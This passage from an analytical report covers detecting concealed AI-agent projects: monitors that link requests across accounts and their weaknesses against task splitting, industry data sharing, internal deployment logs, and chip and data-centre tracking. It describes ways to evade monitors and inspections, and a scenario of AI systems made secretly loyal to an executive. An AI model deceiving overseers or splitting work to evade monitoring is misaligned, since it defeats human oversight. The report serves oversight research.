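| One conversation | Follow-up questions about emergency powers and the courts that review them | A journalist working on an article |
| One account over several months | The legal questions, then drafts of a speech delaying the handover of power | A novelist, or a civil servant planning for emergencies |
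| Several providers together | The legal work, the speech, the list of officers and the transport plan, all paid for by one office | An official exercise |

Even the full record could have an innocent explanation, but by then so few such explanations remain that an investigator could ask the office whether it was running an exercise. A provider can reach the third level with its own records, but nobody routinely has the records needed for the fourth.

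Splitting also hides the size of a project. If a principal spreads a hundred thousand agents evenly over five providers, each provider sees a customer with twenty thousand.

Most screening happens at the first two levels, where the parts look harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which introduces the DecompBench test, finds that leading AI agents refuse harmful tasks much less often when the tasks are split into pieces. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that people already divide misuse among accounts.

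### Monitors that remember one account

A stateful monitor is monitoring software that remembers earlier requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure how much this memory helps.

The researchers needed questions that a commercial model would refuse as dangerous and a weak open model couldn't answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept the 4,042 whose answers several strong models agreed on. A safety-trained model refused 1,227 of these. Removing the ones that weak models could answer left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The researchers then broke these questions into innocuous-looking parts, and did the same with biology questions that commercial models answer freely. The monitor had to tell which parts came from the dangerous questions.

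The paper scores monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A standard safety filter that read one request at a time scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples from the same test.

The stateful version saved up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, from a history of 10 to 400, and judged them together. This raised the trained filter's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Saving requests therefore seems to help most when the model is good at reasoning about them. Even then, false alarms rose considerably when most of a harmful user's requests were ordinary. The sample was also small, at fifty questions.

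The method assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one stable account. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined person could use several accounts, but point out that opening them costs money and can leave a suspicious pattern. The relay networks described earlier ran thousands of accounts, which suggests that an organisation can afford them.

### Monitors that compare accounts

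The 2026 paper by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tries to find one project spread over several accounts. Its monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The software converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations.
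4. When enough evidence has built up, a language model reads those conversations together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

The fourth step takes a lot of compute but rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden among innocent conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, and an innocent conversation as a false alarm if it blocked anything there.

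| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Compares accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Comparing accounts clearly helps, but the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows, and a real provider has far more than a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one. Six testers with full access to the monitor also spent two months trying to defeat it. They found weaknesses that the team then reduced, but Brown and colleagues say that someone who tries hard to disguise a campaign can still hide part of it. The monitor's memory worked better than expected against people who tried to get around the safeguards, because they reused similar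 requests under new accounts.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the provider has no reliable information about who sent each request. The system uses only the meaning of requests. One part learns to group fragments that serve the same harmful aim, even if they are about different subjects. A second part checks that the first isn't just linking requests from strangers interested in the same topic. In tests using a collection of 3.62 million requests, TwinGate recognised more than 76% of harmful aims, with a false alarm rate below 0.2%.

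A later paper with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is much less encouraging. It proves that a provider can't tell from text alone whether separate accounts are working together. For example, three accounts that each ask for one piece of a task could belong to a single group that combines the answers privately, or to three strangers. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on those records has to treat them alike. A more capable model reading the same text can't solve this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

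The paper also calculates how many innocent requests a provider would have to block to stop these attacks. Its data contain 91 harmful tasks split into 365 pieces. Suppose innocent users make one request for each piece, and the provider cannot tell those requests from the attacker's. To stop every task, the provider has to block at least one piece of each, which means blocking at least 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 25%. If it may block only 1% of the innocent requests, it can stop about 4% of the tasks, according to the paper's formula.

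Attacks are easier to detect if innocent customers have long-standing, recognisable accounts, because requests from new accounts then stand out. But this advantage disappears if attackers can keep retrying and learn from what the provider blocks. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including TwinGate, and each one either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests. They conclude that a provider needs other evidence or controls, such as reliable links between identities or a real cost for opening a new one.

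This is a worst case. Anthropic linked accounts through payments and request metadata in its distillation investigations, and an auditor who looks back over several months has more options than software that must allow or block a request immediately. But the proof shows why verified identities, ownership records and payment data are more useful to an auditor than another program that reads the prompts.

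Even a monitor that recognises a harmful project may do so at the wrong moment. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts and marked the period between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. This period had a median length of ten messages for tasks split into parts. Their best type of monitor separated harmful from harmless transcripts well, with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor they tested was poor at raising its first flag within that period. A flag raised too early gives an investigator little to act on, and one raised too late can't prevent the harm, though it can help explain what happened.

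All these monitors look for pieces of tasks that a provider prohibits. The ministers' requests might break no rule, in which case a monitor would first need a description of what to look for. Writing a description that covered the ministers' project but not the opposition's preparations for a disputed election would be difficult and would involve political judgment.

### Ten million accounts and a hundred projects

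Even an accurate monitor is hard to use when the projects it looks for are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 contain a concealed project. A monitor catches 90% of the projects and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, which is better than most of the results above. It finds 90 projects and flags about 10,000 innocent accounts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At an hour per flag, the review would take five or six people a year.

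A second check can help a great deal. If it confirms 90% of the real projects and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent accounts, 81 projects and about 100 innocent accounts remain:

| | Concealed projects | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the first check | 90 | About 10,000 |
| After the second check | 81 | About 100 |

Now 45% of the flags are correct, and a small team could investigate them all. But this calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is rarely true. If both checks use the same prompts, they will tend to flag the same people, such as vaccine researchers, security testers and election lawyers. Suppose the second check wrongly confirms 40% of the innocent accounts flagged by the first. About 4,000 innocent accounts would then remain alongside the 81 projects, and only one flag in fifty would be correct.

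A check that uses a different kind of evidence is more likely to make different mistakes. A vaccine researcher's prompts may look suspicious to any program that reads them, but the research doesn't make them more likely to share a payment card with eleven other accounts. A check on payment cards still isn't fully independent of a check on prompts, because a university department might pay for a dozen researchers' accounts with one card.

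It also matters whether a monitor judges single conversations or whole accounts. The 1.47% in the table above is the false-alarm rate per conversation. If false alarms are independent, a customer who has 100 conversations has a 77% chance of at least one. A provider that investigated every account with a flag would soon be investigating most of its regular customers.

### Cash deposits and futures contracts

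Financial regulators have dealt with split transactions for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. They must also add together the cash deposits made in a business day if they know the deposits are by or for the same person. Someone who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon has therefore made a reportable transaction of $11,000.

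If the deposits go to two different banks, neither has anything to report. Congress therefore made deliberate splitting a crime in itself. A section of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, covers anyone who breaks up transactions to avoid a report or causes a bank to file a false one. The basic penalty is up to five years in prison. The FFIEC, a council of banking regulators, says in its manual for federal bank examiners that the ban applies to transactions with "one or more banks".

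The offence depends on purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $8,000 every evening because that is what the shop takes has done nothing wrong. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew that splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of seizures for splitting deposits and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Congress later restricted such seizures. An AI rule against splitting would also risk penalizing companies that weren't hiding any wrongdoing, since companies often use several providers to get better prices or protect themselves against outages.

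Futures markets rely more on routine reporting. A futures contract is a standard agreement to buy or sell something at a later date, and a trader who holds enough of them can distort the price. Suppose a trader has 2,000 wheat contracts with each of five brokers. Each broker sees a large client, but none can see that this person holds 10,000 contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC, explains that data from the firms that settle trades have the same weakness, because they don't directly identify the beneficial owners. Its large-trader system closes this gap in four steps:

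1. **Daily reports.** Brokers and similar firms report the positions of every trader who exceeds a set level for a commodity.
2. **Identification.** When a firm first reports an account, it has to identify the account to the CFTC on Form 102, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The form asks who owns and controls the account.
3. **Common ownership and control.** Under rules reproduced by the trade site CustomsMobile, a firm treats accounts as one if exactly the same people control their daily trading. Accounts with a common owner can also count as one, usually from a stake of 10%.
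4. **Joining the reports.** The CFTC (2023) adds up each beneficial owner's positions across accounts and firms. It uses the totals to look for price manipulation and to enforce limits on speculation.

The CFTC can also question a trader directly. It says the daily position reports usually cover 70% to 90% of the open contracts in a market. It publishes weekly totals by type of trader, so the public can learn about the market while individual positions stay confidential. A trader who stays below the reporting level at every broker can avoid the daily reports, although a separate rule covers accounts that trade in large volumes.

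Both systems depend on features that AI use mostly lacks:

| Feature | Cash reports | Large-trader reports | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Dollars | Standard contracts | None: providers count tokens, subscriptions or machine hours |
| Customer's identity | Name and usually a taxpayer number | Names of owners and controllers | Often an email address, phone number or payment card |
| Period | One business day | Position at the end of each day | No natural period, as projects can last months |
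| Who joins the records | The Treasury | The CFTC | Nobody |
| Response to splitting | A crime if done to avoid a report | Limits apply to the combined position | At most a breach of contract, unless the project is itself illegal |

Token counts are hard to compare across providers because providers divide text into tokens differently, and a large model may do work that a small one can't do at all. Spending is easier to add up, but discounts and flat-rate subscriptions make it a poor measure of work done. The number of agents a customer can run at once is probably the best measure, though providers would have to agree on how to count agents of different sizes.

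A common customer number is easier to set up for companies than for individuals. Finance already uses the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for organisations that take part in financial transactions. AI providers could ask large business customers for this code. But a new shell company can get its own code, so the provider would also need to know the beneficial owner.

Every trade on an American futures exchange also passes through a firm that the CFTC can oversee, but a principal can run the most revealing steps of an AI project on private hardware, where no provider sees them. A large project would still be conspicuous even if a principal spread it over ten providers. Ten thousand agents, a tenth of the number in the earlier example, would produce more tokens a day than Alibaba's whole distillation campaign probably did at its peak.

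### What AI companies share now

AI companies do exchange some information, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three kinds of information:

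- weaknesses in models, including ways around their safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as building profiles of threat actors. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared information of all three kinds, including collections of known attacks on safeguards, and that this helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures, and the forum has an interest in calling its own scheme a success.

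The agreement doesn't provide for a joint customer list. The ministers in the earlier example have valid accounts, aren't attacking a model and aren't building a biological weapon, so their project would probably fall outside all three categories. It would also go unnoticed at providers that haven't joined, such as SpaceXAI and smaller companies.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the forum to share information about distillation. Cooperation seems to have been cautious. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Useful signals would include account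 details, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts (codes that let companies compare prompts without revealing the text). The NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory that they want providers to share more of these signals.

**Competition law** is the main reason the companies give for limiting what they share. Rivals who know each other's customers and volumes can more easily divide the market or fix prices. In late 2024, American competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left company lawyers with less to rely on. Just Security acknowledges that some sharing about AI security is presumably already legal, but argues that checking each case takes too long.

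There is a precedent for changing this. In 2014 the authorities said that competition law should not obstruct legitimate sharing about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress protected such sharing by statute. A bill introduced in July 2026 by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, would do something similar for AI. It lists six security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with certain weapons, and serious threats to infrastructure. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of those risks. The Just Security article is by people who developed an earlier proposal of this kind and contributed to the bill, so they are advocates for it.

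The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay a model for security reasons. This is more contentious, because critics suspect that such agreements would serve the companies. The Trump administration called a bid for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a private lawsuit over an alleged slowdown. That case isn't about sharing customer data, but it shows that private parties can sue regardless of what federal authorities say, so official guidance may not reassure company lawyers.

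For usage transparency, the bill's list of risks matters more than its exemption for delays. The bill would cover information about a foreign distillation campaign, but probably not information about a domestic political project unless the project also involved one of the six risks.

**Privacy law** creates different obstacles. In the European Union, a provider needs a legal basis to give personal data to a rival, and can't freely reuse billing data for an unrelated purpose. Preventing fraud can be a valid reason, but a shared list of people suspected of crimes is much harder to justify, because data about criminal offences generally require official control or specific legal authorisation. Hashing an email address doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the hash is still meant to identify the same person.

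The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law, restricts disclosure of the content of customers' communications more than disclosure of other customer records. The companies it covers generally can't disclose content without consent, a legal order or another exception. They may give other customer records to private parties, but need a specific exception or legal process to give them to the government. How far the Act applies to conversations with AI models is unsettled. If it does apply, it would make it easier for a provider to share account records with a competitor than with a regulator, though sharing them with a competitor carries more risk under competition law.

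### Who could lawfully hold a joined record

A prosecutor who has grounds to investigate the ministers' office can already get a court order for each provider and combine the results. This avoids most false alarms because the search starts with a named suspect. But it doesn't help anyone discover a project that nobody suspects, and providers may have deleted the prompts by the time the orders arrive.

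An industry body is better placed to hold the raw data than a single provider, which would learn about all its rivals' customers. The body can keep the data from its members and tell them only when several have flagged the same customer. The Frontier Model Forum already has legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange, but it can't compel non-members to take part or demand ownership records from a bank. It also answers to its members, whose senior staff are among the people Forethought most wants outsiders to be able to check.

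A legislature could grant those powers to a public authority. Requiring the reports by law would also reduce the competition problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with its rivals. In Europe, however, a permanent record of everyone's AI use would probably face a serious legal challenge. The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that made telephone and internet companies keep data on all their users indiscriminately. And the ministers in the example could control the record of their own project if the authority answered to them.

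The CFTC's approach suggests a narrower record of large customers' identities and volumes, without their prompts. Most of those customers would be companies, which have no rights under the EU's main data protection law, although their employees and owners do. The reporting threshold would have to be well below the project size that concerns the regulator. For example, a threshold of 1,000 agents would capture a 10,000-agent project spread evenly over up to ten providers.

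Monitoring a smaller population would also be far more practical. If 20,000 customers exceeded the reporting level, a check with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20 of them, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example. But such a register would miss the ministers' project if four aides could do all the work on ordinary subscriptions.

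## Large private data centres and sealed installations

Relays, shell companies and split accounts all still depend on someone else's computer. AI developers and states with their own models and data centres need no outside provider, and neither do customers who run a leading model on an isolated network. These users also avoid the main drawback of open weights, which is lagging behind the best public models. Someone who privately runs Kimi K3.1 Pro is a few months behind those models, while staff at a leading developer can be ahead of them because they use each new model before anyone outside does.

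### Models that only their developer uses

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. A developer may gain more from using a model that can do AI research to build its next model than from selling it as a product that competitors can also buy. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how developers use their own systems.

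The developer may have excellent records that can lead to the principal, including which employee started each job, the prompts, and the accelerators used. The chip maker knows what it sold, and the power company knows how much electricity the site draws, but nobody outside automatically gets the developer's records, so no independent party can read them.

The law has begun to cover internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, both passed and proposed, and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more explicit. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers don't have to include who in the company ran which project, or on how many chips.

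Stix and colleagues propose that developers set rules on who may use an internal system, create a team and a board to supervise it, and give government agencies documents on its capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal use begins. They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange. Officials would learn a good deal about the model, but information about who was using it would stay with the team and the board, both inside the company.

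### An executive who controls the logs

Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious insider threat, because they may hold or demand permissions that nobody else has. In the most extreme case it describes, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models do the same to their successors, and eventually a secretly loyal model is running military equipment. More simply, a few people could reserve the best model for themselves, citing security or productivity, and use it for political strategy or weapons design.

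Forethought proposes, among other remedies, that staff access models that lack the usual safeguards only through an interface that logs and monitors what they do. Reviewers would later look for patterns that are unusual for each person's job. An executive who controls this system could delete log entries or have somebody load a second copy of the model on machines the interface doesn't cover.

A system can make deletions from its log detectable. Each log entry can include a hash (a short code calculated from data) of the entry before it, and the system can send the newest hash to an outside body every hour. Deleting or altering an old entry changes all the later hashes, so the outside body can detect the change without reading any prompts. This method cannot detect work that was never logged.

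Somebody has to compare the log with the hardware to find the second copy of the model. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators and its logged jobs account for 92,000 of them. If the electricity meter shows that all 100,000 are busy, about 8,000 are doing unrecorded work, which is enough for roughly 60,000 agents on the figures worked out below. A project that used only 500 accelerators would probably be hard to distinguish from faulty chips and badly labelled jobs. The comparison also fails if the executive controls the inventory and the meter readings as well as the log, so the power company's own readings are valuable.

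Forethought also suggests requiring several people's permission. This adds little if an executive appoints all the approvers. It is a much better check when some of them work for an outside body and the software won't start without their keys. Even then, they approve a description of the work, and "testing the security of election systems" could describe either a public service or preparation for an attack.

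The third remedy is independent review. Forethought wants outside auditors to have deep access to the model, its training data and preferably the training code, to look for hidden objectives. If a company refuses, Forethought would settle for giving internal teams more access and outside auditors less. That is a poor substitute in the case Forethought worries about most, because the internal team works for the executive. A separate proposal, which would help the auditors somewhat, is for the developer to store a fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places. Anyone who could reach the machines in use could then check that they were running the model the auditors had examined.

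Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but replies that some, such as contract terms between a developer and a government, can't be changed unless both sides agree. It also thinks many people who would seize power are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means. This second reply is fairly convincing for logging. An executive can switch off an hourly message to a regulator, but the regulator will notice that the messages have stopped. Whether that matters depends on what the regulator can and will do about it.

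### States and isolated networks

In 2024 Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a GPT-4 model on a network with no connection to the internet, and Google sells its Gemini models for use in customers' own isolated data centres. These models are closed, but the developer may never see a prompt, much like a company that has released open weights. The developer still knows who the customer is and roughly how much hardware the customer has.

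The main difference is that these customers have a contract with the provider. A customer on an isolated network still needs someone to bring in new versions and repairs. Before each update, the provider could require a signed total of the tokens processed since the last one, plus a hash of the customer's log. A bank might well accept that. An intelligence agency would be more likely to give the figures to a court or a legislative committee than to a private company. That would be better for oversight, provided the committee includes opposition members.

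A state can use an AI system, own the data centre it runs in and employ the people who inspect it. In the United States, inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments, with wide access to records. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. A leader who wanted to avoid review of a sealed AI system could presumably do the same, and the project might be over before a court ruled. Forethought suggests that governments buy military AI from several independent developers. This would partly address the problem, because each developer would know something about what the state was doing and have its own reasons to object.

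### Following the chips

If nobody inside will talk and no outsider can read the logs, a regulator has to start from the hardware. A few companies design nearly all advanced accelerators, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Sellers record each chip's serial number, but they can check only its first buyer, as Heim and Egan pointed out.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this and had never before acknowledged it publicly, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted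 any chips and had complied with export law.

The testimony also gave new details about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the US government blacklisted in November. Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, but the chips arrived inside computers that often stayed in their boxes at the data centre for weeks or months. According to AP, Huang said Nvidia came to feel Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after it had bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to NPR, Huang also said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press.

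*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range shows that sales records alone reveal little.

A chip registry would extend the seller's record. Each owner would have to report when it sold or moved a chip, and inspectors would visit and compare serial numbers with the list. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a fraction *p* of an owner's chips is missing, the probability that all *n* chips in a sample are present is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an owner claims 10,000 chips but has sold 1% of them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of revealing this. If it has sold 10%, a sample of 29 gives the same chance.

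That arithmetic works only if the inspector chooses which chips to check. An owner who decides which boxes to open can pass the inspection even if the rest are empty. Megaspeed's reluctance doesn't prove it was doing this, but Nvidia could not rule it out. A seller's only sanction is to stop selling to the owner, while a government can also fine the owner or seize the hardware.

### Checking where a chip is

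Location verification would let the regulator check more often and without a visit. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond came from no more than 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shanghai couldn't pass for one in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometres away.

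In practice, networks route traffic indirectly and add their own delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the data centres just across the water in Malaysia, or one building from the next.

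Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date. The requirement leaves out American data centres, and the chips covered so far are a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold.

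Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad. The act had not passed by 4 December, but it is one of three bills bound for the annual defence package. According to Faisal, the other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which also contains language against Chinese companies remotely using chips in other countries, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chip-making equipment.

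The Commerce Department could choose among methods including inspections, statements from the companies and location signals. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, but it announced a compulsory tracking tool by the end of the month, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

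*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could hide violations beforehand. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the first criticism is plainly right, because the sampling calculation above depends heavily on surprise.

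Location signals wouldn't have settled Nvidia's doubts about Megaspeed's boxes, because a chip that is switched off can't respond. It might be in storage, broken or in another country, and someone would have to open the box to find out. The act also deals with exports, so it wouldn't track chips that an American developer installs in the United States, where much of the use that worries Forethought would take place.

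### How many chips does a fleet of agents need?

Whether physical tracking can reveal a project depends on the project's size. The earlier estimate of 3,200 to 32,000 accelerators for a hundred thousand agents considered only memory. Processing speed gives a second limit, and a fleet needs enough of both. The calculation is:

accelerators = agents × tokens per second for each agent ÷ tokens per second from each accelerator

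Few companies publish how many tokens their chips produce in real service. DeepSeek published figures for one day in February 2025, when it used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips to produce 168 billion output tokens. Each chip therefore averaged about 1,070 output tokens a second, including the time spent reading users' inputs. DeepSeek's models used 37 billion parameters for each token. K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion, so if the computing time per token rises in proportion, each chip would produce about 380 tokens a second. A hundred thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second would produce five million tokens a second, which would take about 13,000 chips.

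Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are much faster. In September 2025 LMSYS, the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, tested a DeepSeek model on them and measured 13,386 output tokens a second from each chip generating output and 26,156 input tokens a second from each chip processing input. With the same mix of input and output as in DeepSeek's service and the same adjustment for K3.1 Pro's size, a Blackwell chip would generate about 2,600 output tokens a second. This is a best case, because the test used short inputs and an agent on a long task may have to process much longer ones.

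| Agents | H800 chips, from DeepSeek's service | Power | Blackwell chips, from the LMSYS test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 130 | 0.2 MW | 19 | 0.03 MW |
| 10,000 | 1,300 | 1.6 MW | 190 | 0.3 MW |
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 16 MW | 1,900 | 3.4 MW |
| 1 million | 130,000 | 160 MW | 19,000 | 34 MW |

The power figures assume 10 kW for a server with eight H800s and 130 kW for a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, and exclude cooling. Memory requirements could raise the Blackwell figures considerably. If each agent needs 17 GB of working memory, as in the more demanding of the earlier examples, a hundred thousand agents would need over 9,000 Blackwell chips and about 16 MW of power.

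A thousand agents could therefore run on part of a single rack. Nobody could find such an installation by looking for unusual buildings or electricity bills, and a chip registry would show only a small customer like many others. Ten thousand agents need between three racks and a medium-sized computer hall. At the low end of that range, they would also stay under the new BIS limit on serving Chinese-owned companies, which is equivalent to roughly 300 Blackwell chips.

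The hardware to run a hundred thousand agents costs at least tens of millions of dollars and uses as much electricity as several thousand homes. A registry should show who bought that many chips, and the power company would certainly know about the site, but it would still be an unremarkable data centre. A million agents need tens or hundreds of megawatts, which usually means a new substation and years of planning, so the project would be very hard to hide. The 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of a year's smuggling could run about a million agents if they were as fast as DeepSeek's, but they would more likely be scattered among dozens of buyers.

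These thresholds will change as chips and software improve. The Blackwell figures are about seven times better than the H800 figures, though partly because one set comes from a laboratory test and the other from a working service. A registry that excluded purchases under 2,000 chips would have missed 15,000 agents on the older hardware and could miss 100,000 on the newer. Regulators could partly avoid this by setting thresholds in computing performance, as BIS did in November, but no hardware threshold can account for better software, which also raises the number of agents per chip.

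The table is much less reassuring about large AI developers. A company that already operates 200,000 accelerators could assign 13,000 of them, less than 7% of the total, to a private project without buying more chips or drawing more power. Satellite imagery and utility data would then show nothing new.

### Electricity, heat and hidden buildings

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which the owner must remove. Large sites therefore have rows of fans or cooling towers, in addition to a substation and backup generators. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of the largest sites, and estimates their power partly from the visible cooling equipment. In late 2025 it estimated that it had covered around 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Most of these sites had been announced by their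 owners, so the evidence that the method works comes mainly from data centres that nobody was trying to hide.

A principal who wanted to hide a large data centre could put it in an existing factory that already used a lot of power, cool it with river water, or divide it among several smaller buildings. Each option has drawbacks. Splitting a training run across distant sites, for example, slows it down because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Agents mostly work separately, so splitting them across sites slows them down far less. Twenty sites running 5,000 agents each would use less than 1 MW per site even on H800s, about as much as a large office building. Methods that would find a secret training centre could therefore miss an equally large computing project that only ran finished models.

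Electricity companies have better information than satellite images provide. They know the customer's name and hour-by-hour consumption, and they receive applications for new connections years in advance. The named customer may be a shell company, as can also happen with a cloud provider's customers. A state can also stop its own utilities from disclosing this information or generate power on a military base, leaving other countries to rely on images, customs data and intelligence.

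### Learning what a data centre is used for

A regulator that has found the building and counted the chips knows the maximum number of agents the owner could run, but not whether the chips are being used to design drugs, answer customers or plan to overturn an election. A steady load around the clock might come from a popular service with users in many countries or from a fleet of agents working for one principal.

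The best-known design for finding out more is in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to an AI model called Chinchilla. It is meant to verify rules about training:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, with the time.
2. The owner keeps records of every large training run, showing how the weights developed from start to finish.
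3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The owner has to show which training run each one came from, and the inspectors can repeat parts of the run to check.
4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

Inspectors don't have to watch the chips all the time under this design. A big training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so a small sample is very likely to include some that took part. An owner also can't easily invent a false training history that leads to the right weights. The design tries to keep the owner's model and data confidential.

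This kind of record would be less informative about the use of a finished model, because the weights don't change while a model is answering questions. A fingerprint could show that a chip was running K3.1 Pro on Tuesday afternoon, but it would be the same whether the model was being used for hospital administration or a coup. Finding a model that the owner had never declared would be important, and is probably the most such a record could contribute to usage transparency.

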